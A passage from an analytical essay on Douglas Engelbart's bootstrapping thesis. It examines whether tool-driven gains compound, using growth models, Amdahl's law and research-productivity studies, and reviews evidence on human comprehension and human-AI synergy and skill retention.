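Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it and see that it works. Now they had to trust a machine's output, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof.

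Whoever is right about proof, the understanding here is partial. A mathematician who has studied the argument can explain the strategy and say what would happen if one arrangement failed the check, but her only explanation for why all of them pass is that the computer checked each one. Two later proofs made the result more certain without giving people a much better idea of why the arrangements pass. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had verified the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

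The clearest case of someone lacking her own understanding is a person who only relays a model's explanation. She tells a colleague, correctly and fluently, that a bridge had to close because of metal fatigue. When he asks why an older bridge nearby is still open, she can't answer. If she had questioned the model until she could work out such answers herself, she would have gained some understanding.

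In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) call this kind of situation "Epistemia", in which a person has an answer and feels that she knows, but has not judged it herself. They contrast language models with search engines, which return documents and leave people to compare them. Their argument is conceptual and relies partly on the disputed claim that language models do not form beliefs or models of the world. But the worry about the user does not depend on that claim, because the person with the bridge explanation would understand no more if she had memorized a human engineer's words.

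### Feeling that one understands

She may not notice the problem until her colleague asks. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, because trying to explain a device showed people how little they knew about it.

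The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but the drop appeared again in other groups of students. It was much stronger for devices than for facts, procedures or the plots of films, so general overconfidence does not explain it. People were especially overconfident about devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. They may have mistaken seeing the parts for knowing how they work. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same kind of drop in 2013 when they asked people to explain political policies. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found it again in 2021, but they could not reproduce Fernbach's finding that explaining a policy makes people's opinions more moderate.

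In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching the Internet produces a similar illusion. In the basic design, one group searched online for answers to a few questions, such as how a zipper works, while another group answered without outside help. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. The difference remained when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the searches returned nothing useful.

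Fisher and colleagues concluded that people confuse what they can look up with what they know. Adrian Ward's 2021 experiments support this: people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions expected to do better on a later quiz without it. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh reproduced the inflated confidence in 2023, but suggested that some of it may have a simpler cause, familiarity with the material. People who saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations became as confident as people who had searched.

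In the nearest counterpart with a language model, published online in 2025, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help and estimate their own scores. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. This does not show that they overestimated their understanding, since someone can misjudge how many answers are right without believing that she could explain them. A closer test would be to let people ask a model how a lock works, take the model away, and have them rate their understanding before and after writing an explanation.

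### Understanding shared by a group

No single person understands everything that a large project depends on. Researchers on distributed cognition therefore study how people, artifacts and established practices share the work, as *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains. The extended-mind argument, by contrast, concerns what belongs to one person. The best-known example of distributed cognition comes from Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which describes how a team navigates a large navy ship. Near land, some sailors take the bearings of landmarks, another records them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position.

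Rupert reports that Hutchins attributed mental states to such teams as a whole, including some that no individual member has. Rupert set this claim aside because it is unclear what it would mean for a group to have a mind. The team can do something that its members could not do separately. But a sailor who reads a bearing off an instrument may have no idea how the others use that bearing. A plotter who knows why three lines rarely meet at a single point, and can tell from the gap that a bearing is wrong, understands much more of the result.

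In 1985 John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knower is the community. He also argued that it is often more rational to rely on an expert than to think for oneself. His argument is a good defence of knowledge that depends on other people, but it does not show that someone who relies on an expert shares the expert's understanding.

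In Hardwig's example, each part of the work presumably had someone who could answer questions about it. That may not be true if every specialist relies on a model for their part. The group could then have a correct result that no member can explain.

### A working criterion of comprehension

Engelbart wrote of a person gaining enough comprehension for his particular needs, so a criterion for comprehension should allow for degrees and for different purposes. A person comprehends something, for a given purpose, to the extent that she can explain why it is so, draw conclusions she hasn't been given, say what would change under different conditions, and find the mistakes in a faulty account of it. Someone else should choose the questions, and they should be new to her, since her own sense of how well she understands is not enough.

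During the test she may use paper, a calculator or her own notes, as long as she still has to do the explaining. She may not consult a person or program that can supply the explanation. If she has to take part of the work on trust, as everyone does with the four-colour proof, she should be able to say which part, why she trusts it and what would follow if it were wrong. A group comprehends something if at least one member meets this standard for each part, and somebody can explain how the parts fit together.

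The line between permitted and forbidden tools is not sharp. A spreadsheet that someone else built may contain much of the reasoning in its formulas, so an examiner would have to ask the person using it about the formulas as well as the results.

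## Improving how we improve: the claim that gains compound

In the last part of his 1962 report, Engelbart turned the bootstrapping thesis into a plan for research.

### The 1962 plan

Engelbart's main rule was to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue later ones. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving a person minute-by-minute use of a computer with a display screen, along with new ways of thinking and working that used it.

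Not long before, Engelbart would have recommended starting with controlled experiments, using trained subjects and careful records, but he now wanted to turn loose a group of four to six energetic people. He asked only that they be able to tell when they had made an improvement and which of two competing innovations was worth more. He wanted them to work quickly and roughly, as if putting up scaffolding to get a look around, because ideas that seemed essential from the ground might look obsolete from higher up. Working this way was faster, but it left a small team of enthusiasts to judge their own progress with no other group for comparison.

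Engelbart gave nine reasons for choosing computer programmers as the first people to augment, several of which concerned the convenience of the experiment. A programmer can work alone on a large, realistic problem without a library of reference material. She works with program text, which has an unambiguous form that a computer can process. It is also easier to tell whether a programmer has improved than whether a diplomat has, because few complex designs other than programs can face so strict a test as "Does it actually work?"

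His last reason matters most for the compounding claim. Research on augmentation would require a lot of programming, so anything that made programmers better would speed up the research. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. The researchers were "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", and the kind of programming they needed to get good at was whatever kind their research required. For example, a programmer who spends two days a week hunting for errors might write a search program that cuts this to one. She can then spend the free day improving the search program.

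Engelbart divided the work into numbered activities. A1, the initial group, would test the idea by augmenting its own programming. Once it succeeded, A2 and A3 would replace it. A2 would build tools for the researchers in both groups, and A3 would turn the results into practical systems for people outside, starting with programmers. A4 would work on getting people to accept the new techniques and apply them to society's most critical problems. Engelbart described A2 as lifting itself by its bootstraps while A3 siphoned its products to the world.

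A3's first general product would be CAUG-I, short for Computer Augmentation System. It would combine a basic kit of problem-solving tools with a second kit for making more tools, so that users such as biologists or lawyers could extend the system to suit their own work.

### A, B and C

About thirty years later, Engelbart described the same strategy in terms that fit any organization. The labels of the later model are easy to confuse with those of the 1962 plan, where A1 to A4 are four parts of a research programme and none of them is the later model's A. Engelbart (2003) added to the confusion in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, a talk at an IBM symposium, where his figure captions credit the later model to the 1962 report.

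*Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991) outlined the model that Douglas Engelbart developed the following year. The A activity is an organization's ordinary work. The B activity improves how people do A, and the C activity improves how they do B. In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, A work in Congress includes passing legislation, and B work includes adopting a new tool for tracking issues or managing budgets. The Institute describes most B work as "once and done", and C work as barely noticeable in most organizations.

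In a hospital laboratory, testing blood samples is the A activity. A small team that buys faster analysers and rearranges the benches does B work. Suppose the team's changes keep getting in the technicians' way, so the manager tells it to try each change on one bench first and write down what went wrong. She is doing C work, because she has improved how the laboratory improves.

In *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) argued that money spent on A gives a "one-shot boost", money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C makes that rate rise faster. He called the effects of B and C "single and double compounding".

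That name promises too much. Let A₀ be the laboratory's output at the start, B₀ the initial yearly gain, and C the amount by which the yearly gain itself grows each year. If the effort at C stays constant, the yearly gain after t years is B₀ + C·t, and adding up the gains gives

A(t) = A₀ + B₀·t + C·t²/2.

Suppose the laboratory starts at 100 tests an hour, the B team adds 10 a year, and the manager's C work makes each year's gain 1 larger than the last. The laboratory runs 250 tests an hour after ten years and 850 after thirty, compared with 200 and 400 without the C work. But growth is still only quadratic, so the annual growth rate falls from 10 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after ten years and under 5 per cent after thirty. A further level, D, that improved C at a constant rate would add a cubic term, but the percentage growth rate would still eventually fall.

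Growth is exponential only if the products of the work feed back into it. Engelbart included this feedback in the model, and wrote that this was when the term "bootstrapping" became a permanent part of his thinking. He assumed that B and C could each use some of their own products, and he looked for capabilities that people at all three levels need, such as spotting problems, introducing solutions and learning from the results. The manager might set up a searchable record of every trial. Technicians could use it to trace a faulty result, the B team to plan the next change, and the manager to improve the trials themselves.

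The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* compares two imaginary organizations that make the same ambitious change, one as an ordinary project and the other with help from an active C team. The first keeps improving step by step, while the second gets faster at improving. The comparison includes no figures. In its other account of the model, the institute writes that C work can move an organization from an "incremental" to an "exponential" curve, but this would be true only if enough of the benefit returned to the people doing the improving.

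### Why rivals might share C work

Engelbart wanted organizations to do C work together, in what he later called improvement communities. A company's A work may be full of secrets, but he argued that B work is less secret and that C work is surprisingly similar even in very different businesses. Two laboratories competing for the same hospital contracts may both want to know how long to run a trial before trusting the result. He pictured companies cooperating "out of their back doors" while they competed at the front. Engelbart and Engelbart added that an advanced trial group is expensive, so members who pooled their money would share the risk and have more left for A and B work.

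In 2003 Engelbart called such work "pre-competitive" and gave two examples. Competing companies had worked together on quality benchmarks and standards, including ISO 9000, and the US Department of Defense had made a relatively small investment in what became the Internet.

The 1991 paper calls getting better at improving a key to an organization's "competitive edge", but companies that share the work gain no edge over one another, and a company outside the group may be able to wait and copy the results. Engelbart's examples suggest that somebody needs a reason to pay for benefits that others will enjoy. He thought the work particularly suited governments, public institutions and broad consortia, which seems right.

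### What Engelbart promised

Near the start of his 1962 report, Engelbart wrote that he saw no particular reason not to expect gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable to those in personal travel "since horseback and sailboat days". Taken literally, this is roughly a hundredfold gain, since a rider might average 5 or 6 miles an hour over a day and an airliner flies at about 550.

The comparison with travel doesn't require gains to compound. Travel became faster through a series of inventions, including the railway, the car and the jet engine, and then the gains largely stopped. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of 1960. A person's intellectual effectiveness could likewise rise a hundredfold in a few large steps and then level off.

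The other figure comes from Joe, the fictional expert who demonstrates the system. He tells his visitor that three people working together on it seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person, and "perhaps ten times as effective" as three similar people without it. The figure is illustrative, since neither the team nor the system existed. Engelbart admitted that the picture was fanciful but believed it was conservative. Even a measured tenfold gain would not show whether another would follow.

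### The argument as a set of premises

Engelbart never set out the compounding claim as a formal argument, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Better tools, with the methods and training to use them, raise people's ability to solve problems.
2. Building such tools is itself a matter of solving problems.
3. The ability that people gain from the tools carries over to building tools.
4. Each round of improvement is not much harder than the last.
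5. No step that people have to do at a fixed pace limits the cycle.

Tools can help people solve problems, as written arithmetic shows. But this is also true of tools whose benefits never compound, so the argument for compounding depends on its other premises.

Engelbart reasoned that his researchers were making tools for people with complex intellectual problems, and that they had such problems themselves. But these problems vary widely. Diplomats have them too, yet a program for comparing drafts of a treaty may be of no use to someone debugging a display. Starting with programmers was a good answer to this, because the users' problems and the toolmakers' problems were then nearly the same. The overlap was still incomplete, since toolmakers also have to decide what is worth building, find money for it and persuade other people to change their habits. Engelbart thought that winning acceptance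 might in time become the most critical problem, and a faster way to find programming errors does little to help with that.

Experiments are needed to test whether the gains carry over. The student who practised recalling digits made no such gain with letters, so a large gain at one task may do nothing for a similar one. Researchers could ask comparable programmers to build the same feature, some with the old tools and some with the new, and see who finishes first. They would also have to count the time spent making the new tools. A program that took 160 hours to write and saves its author an hour a week will take about three years to make up that time.

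The premise about difficulty conflicts with Engelbart's own rule of taking the quickest gains first, which leaves the slower ones for later. He wrote that the early tools would help the researchers tackle "the tougher or slower possibilities". His thesis therefore holds only if the team's ability rises at least as fast as the difficulty. He was optimistic mainly because dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements, each of which would set off others. He expected progress to continue until all of those disciplines stalled.

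By 2003 Engelbart acknowledged that returns on B work eventually start to fall, and he used this to argue for investing in C. But he gave no reason why returns on C should not fall too. If they do, adding a higher level of improvement only delays the problem.

### How much depends on the feedback

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let S stand for a team's ability with its tools, starting at 1. If nothing got harder, a team twice as able would improve its tools twice as fast. Now suppose that the work does get harder as S rises, and that the difficulty slows the team down by a factor of S^β. The rate of improvement, dS/dt, is then c·S/S^β. With φ = 1 − β, this becomes

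dS/dt = c·S^φ.

Here c is the rate of improvement at the start, and φ (phi) is the net effect of past gains on the next one. When φ is 1, the work is not getting harder, and S grows by a constant percentage. When φ is 0, the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel out, so S grows by the same amount every year. When φ is negative, the extra difficulty outweighs the extra ability, and each year's gain is smaller than the last.

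For φ other than 1, the solution is S(t) = [1 + (1 − φ)·c·t]^(1/(1 − φ)). For φ = 1, it is e^(c·t), the formula for continuous compound interest. The figures below assume that c is 0.1 per year and that the team's size and working hours stay the same.

| φ | S after 30 years | S after 60 years | Years for S to go from 1 to 2 | Years for S to go from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 15 | 60 |
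| 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 16 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 403 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

All four teams start out improving at the same rate, and for several years an observer might have trouble telling them apart. After five years the team with φ = 0 has reached 1.5 and the team with φ = 1 about 1.65. After sixty years the gap is enormous. A few good years in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence about whether its gains compound.

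Any φ above 0 counts as compounding in the broad sense, because each gain makes the next one larger. But with φ = 0.5, growth is quadratic, as in the hospital laboratory, and the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Only φ = 1 gives the steady percentage growth of a savings account.

When φ is above 1, growth diverges, which means that S becomes infinite in a finite time. If φ = 2, the team needs five years to go from 1 to 2 and two and a half to go from 2 to 4, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … is 10, so all the doublings fit within ten years. Well before then, something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to run an experiment or deliver a part, would limit a real team's progress.

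### The step that tools do not shorten

Someone who flies from London to Paris may spend an hour in the air and three hours getting to, through and away from airports. A plane that made the crossing instantly would cut the journey only from four hours to three. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a calculation that the processors can share. Engineers now call this limit Amdahl's law.

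Suppose a fraction p of a job can go s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The job used to take 1 unit of time and now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the speed-up is

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of the time went on preparation. If tools made the preparation twice as fast, he would work about 1.7 times as fast overall, and if they made it ten times as fast, about 4.3 times. If preparation took no time, the speed-up would be 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times.

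This ceiling also slows the cycle of improvement. Suppose S measures only how fast the tools do the preparatory work, and toolmakers improve them at a rate proportional to their own overall speed, with c = 0.1. With no fixed step, S would reach 20 after thirty years. If 15 per cent of the toolmakers' original working time cannot be shortened, S reaches only about 8.7 in the same time. After that, further improvements add very little to the toolmakers' speed, and S approaches a straight line, rising by at most 0.67 a year.

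Engelbart could answer that the remaining 15 per cent isn't fixed, because a better concept or a better display may let a person see the answer sooner. He also cared about problems that people could not solve before, and a speed-up is the wrong measure for those. Both replies are fair, but the limit is hard to escape altogether, because augmentation keeps a person in the cycle and tools have so far only modestly changed how fast people read, judge and learn.

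### Whether each round gets harder

Economists have tried to estimate how quickly research in general gets harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the effective number of researchers working on them, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had not changed, each researcher was contributing less than one-eighteenth as much to it.

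These figures give a rough value for φ. If the growth rate stays constant while research effort rises, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. Effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or about 7 per cent a year, and Bloom and colleagues put the growth of chips at 35 per cent a year, so β is 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also report a β of 0.2 for Moore's law when they adjust for wages in two other ways. For the US economy as a whole from 1930 to 2015, they report a β of 2.5 or 2.6, which makes φ about −1.5.

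In the earlier example, a team of constant size would reach about 10.5 after thirty years with φ = 0.8, and about 2.4 with φ = −1.5. Chips are close to a best case for Engelbart, because engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. The estimate already includes whatever help this gave them, and φ is still below 1. Chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept adding researchers. Engelbart hoped instead that a team would improve faster because of what it had already built. Automated researchers might add effort faster than companies can hire people, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that this could outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

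Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on the definition of an idea. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold, because a chip was gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark. It is the right benchmark for the claim that gains compound at a steady rate, so this objection weakens the paper's title more than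 the use of its figures here.

Other objections are harder to dismiss. Guzey and colleagues argue that results from different fields are not comparable, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress in medicine by years of life saved instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues also reject total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the growth of labour and capital does not explain, as a measure of innovation. The estimate of −1.5 depends on this measure. The blog Nintil notes that including Intel strongly affects the semiconductor results, and suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is near the middle of the versions they tried, so Intel alone probably does not explain it.

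Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues took slow growth as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find, although growth also depends on things like regulation and competition. They linked census records of US companies to patents from 1977 onwards to study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. Patents per dollar of research rose. In the 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s about 40 per cent more. Companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that remained after the researchers allowed for patents did decline.

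If Fort and colleagues are right, φ for finding ideas may be much higher than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. But Fort and colleagues caution that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates are not causal. Their results would also still leave a difficulty in Engelbart's cycle, at a different step. A toolmaker benefits from an idea only when it changes how she works, and the cycle may be weak between the idea and that change.

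None of these studies measured comprehension, and the choice of scale matters even more for comprehension than for transistors. Suppose forecasters' understanding of storms improves by the same amount each time their computers double in power. If computing power had a φ of 1, it would grow exponentially, but understanding would grow linearly, with a φ of 0.

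## How to measure whether a tool has augmented a person

A team can estimate φ for its own work only if it measures its ability several times on the same scale. Engelbart planned to measure much less, since his first researchers only had to recognize and compare their own improvements. He wrote that if they were making headway, nobody would need a "carefully worded criterion of effectiveness" to see it. They would write a program to a given specification faster than before, or take over someone else's complicated program and find its flaws sooner. He also wanted a small group to assess progress, but it would be part of the project.

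In Engelbart's fictional demonstration, the expert user Joe mostly offers testimony. He says that sociologists, biologists, lawyers and others gained "personally thrilling" abilities after fifteen hours of training, and that all believed the gain would justify the equipment's cost.

Impressions are enough when gains are large, since nobody needs a trial to see that a calculator speeds up long division. But to know that a tool has helped, people have to know how well they would have done without it, and a team that keeps no record of its starting point cannot recover one later. Its members also improve with practice and want the tool to work, both of which can make the tool seem more helpful than it is. Engelbart reserved careful measurement for a team without obvious gains, so a successful team would have the weakest records of its progress. Impressions are even less useful for judging whether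 gains compound, because in the first few years a team whose gains compound looks much like any other improving team.

### Four measures

Suppose a person working alone scores 40 out of 100 on a set of problems. An AI system scores 80, and the two together score 70. After some weeks of working with the AI, she tries a new, equally hard set alone and scores 35.

Her assisted gain is the pair's score minus her own original score, or +30. This is the figure that matters when the AI isn't allowed to do the job alone, for instance because a doctor has to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

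Synergy, the pair's score minus the better of the two separate scores, is −10. This definition is common in research on people and AI. Engelbart used "synergism" more broadly, for any organization that yields more than its parts. Someone who only wants correct answers would get more of them by letting this AI work alone, which would be automation.

Her retained gain is her score after the tool is gone minus her score before she had it, or −5. This figure has to be compared with that of someone who didn't use the tool, because scores also change for other reasons. If a similar person practised without the AI and went from 40 to 50, she is 15 points behind where ordinary practice might have taken her.

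The last measure is how much the tool speeds up the next advance in people's tools or methods. This can't be inferred from the other three figures. Two people could both have gains of +30, −10 and −5, and one might use the AI to build a better tool in half the usual time while the other builds nothing. Improvement could still compound despite the retained loss, as long as she keeps the AI, but the loss suggests that any compounding is happening in the system and not in her own understanding.

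If the problems require only answers, a person may retain a gain without comprehension, which requires her to explain the answers and solve new variations of the problems.

### Asking the user

Creative work is harder to score because it has no correct answer. *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) compares two people using the same word processor. A researcher can time how long a clerk takes to produce a hundred form letters, but timing someone writing a short story would reveal very little.

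The Creativity Support Index is a questionnaire modelled on a NASA survey of workload, and it takes about five minutes. It covers six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. After using a tool, a person rates two statements about each factor from 0 to 10, such as "I was able to be very creative while doing the activity". Adding the two ratings gives each factor a subtotal of up to 20.

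The person then sees all 15 pairs of factors and chooses the one in each pair that matters more for the task. The number of times she chooses a factor, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The researcher multiplies each subtotal by its weight, adds the products and divides by 3. Since the weights add up to 15, the highest possible score is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100.

Suppose an illustrator fills in the questionnaire after an hour with a sketching program:

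| Factor | Ratings | Subtotal | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8, 7 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Expressiveness | 7, 7 | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Results worth effort | 6, 6 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Immersion | 5, 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Enjoyment | 9, 9 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Collaboration | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 205, so the program scores about 68. If another illustrator gave the same ratings but ranked the factors in the opposite order, the program would score only 53. Cherry and Latulipe therefore warn that a score applies only to a particular combination of tool, task and kind of user. Google Docs scored about 88 on average when 16 novice writers used it to write stories together, but that is weak evidence of how well it would suit a novelist working alone.

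The scores are also only moderately stable. Twelve people sketched with a simple drawing program for half an hour, then again three weeks later. The average score hardly changed, from 64.5 to 64.1, but the reliability of individual scores was about 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two sessions.

The index is useful for finding where a tool frustrates people, but it records only what they report. None of its 12 statements covers whether they learned anything or could now do more without the tool. An illustrator may rate a program highly even though it makes all her drawings look alike. Cherry and Latulipe meant researchers to use the index alongside other measures.

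Researchers have not settled on what those other measures should be. In 2019 Jonas Frich and colleagues reviewed 143 computing papers on creativity support tools and found no agreed definition of such a tool. In 2020 Christian Remy and colleagues reviewed how these tools are evaluated and found no common approach. Most of the tools in the 2019 review were one-off prototypes that researchers had built for their own studies, so the findings were hard to compare. Even a good prototype also contributes nothing to later improvement if it falls out of use once its study ends, because nobody uses it to build the next tool.

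### What people and AI achieve together

Research on AI assistance has produced far more comparable numbers. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI that classify or predict, not chatbots.

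To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The average assisted gain was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and the average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone, as in the worked example.

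The average combines opposite results. Synergy was +0.46 when people were better than the AI at a task and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one team that ran the same experiment with different materials. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, which seems plausible but is a hypothesis. If it is right, this kind of synergy will become rarer as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, at least where a person makes the final choice.

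Synergy also seemed to depend on the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 when they created something such as a text or an image. The +0.19 comes from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two figures was significant.

These experiments leave out what interested Engelbart most, which was solving problems that had seemed insoluble. Each experiment had to include scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so the analysis excluded problems that one or both could not attempt without the other. Also, when the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, so comparing the pair with that score is slightly unfair to the pair.

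The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis. In a typical study, people had one session with no practice trials, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Engelbart would have expected a new tool to help little under these conditions, because he thought its value depended on methods and training.

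Berger and colleagues estimated synergy at +0.12 when people got feedback showing them the right answers and −0.17 when they did not. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This fits Engelbart's view, but only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. None of the studies assigned some people to get feedback and others not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

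The pattern is almost the same for generative AI, even though language models can discuss a problem as well as give an answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and found an average assisted gain of 0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35. Synergy was higher when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only a correlation.

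The two figures are not equally reliable. The assisted gain draws on 451 experiments, but smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The synergy estimate uses only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and describe these checks as small. They also say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

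### Creativity after the help has gone

Researchers have measured retained gains mostly in students and people learning a skill. For creative tasks, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, from two experiments. In both, people did three rounds of a task with or without help from a language model, played the video game Snake for a minute, and then did the same kind of task without help.

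The first experiment tested divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different ideas. The 460 participants had two minutes to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. In each round, one group saw seven ideas from the language model GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a control group saw nothing. A separate model, trained on human judgements, rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5.

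Participants showed no clear gain while they had assistance. The model's ideas scored almost half a point higher than those of the people who saw them, but those people did no better than the control group. They may have preferred their own ideas or failed to recognize better ones. In the final round, the people who had seen strategies were less original than the control group. Those who had seen ideas did not differ significantly from the control group, but they found the round easier than the other groups did, so a questionnaire about the experience would have favoured their tool.

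The second experiment, with 640 people, tested convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that fits. Participants saw three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and looked for a word that goes with all of them, in this case "book". People who received the model's answers did best while they had them, but the answers did not make them better afterwards. People who received hints instead of answers scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group in the final rounds, with a wide confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.6 points.

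The coaching did more harm than the finished answers, which is surprising because good teachers usually give hints. Each experiment lasted 10 to 12 minutes, so the participants may have had too little time to absorb the strategies. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured what carried over from one task to the next, not how a year of using a chatbot affects creativity.

### When everyone has the same ideas

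Average individual scores can rise even when the group as a whole does worse. Suppose ten people each think of six ideas, with no overlap, for a total of 60. With a tool, each person thinks of eight, but four of those are the same for everyone and the other four are unique. Each person now has more ideas, but the group has only 4 + 10 × 4 = 44 different ones.

There is some evidence of this effect. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who could get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Kumar and colleagues found that while people had a model's help, the ideas in each group were about as varied as the control group's. In the final round, the people who had seen the model's strategies produced ideas that were more alike, though they could no longer see the strategies.

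In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a synthesis of a research workshop, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) call such narrowing "mechanized convergence". They leave open how AI's effects on thinking develop over prolonged use. The question matters for compounding because Engelbart expected progress to come from dozens of disciplines contributing different improvements. If toolmakers all start from the same suggestions, each may work faster while the group explores fewer kinds of tool.

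### A test of the compounding claim

An experiment on compounding would have to follow toolmakers through several rounds of improvement. Researchers could recruit similar teams of programmers, give them the same tool, and ask each team to make it 25 per cent better. Independent examiners would judge the improvement by having people use the tool on new problems. In each later round, each team would have to improve its version by another 25 per cent.

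The researchers would randomly assign the teams to two groups. Teams in one group would work with the latest version of their own tool. Teams in the control group would build the same improvements but keep working with the original version. Both groups would get the same practice at building tools, so a difference between them should come from using the improved versions.

The table shows how many weeks each round might take if the first takes 10 weeks and a tool that is 25 per cent better makes its builders 25 per cent faster.

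| Work needed for each further 25 per cent | Tool the team works with | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a quarter | Original | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Rises by a quarter | Latest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rises by half | Original | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Rises by half | Latest | 10 | 12 | 14.4 |

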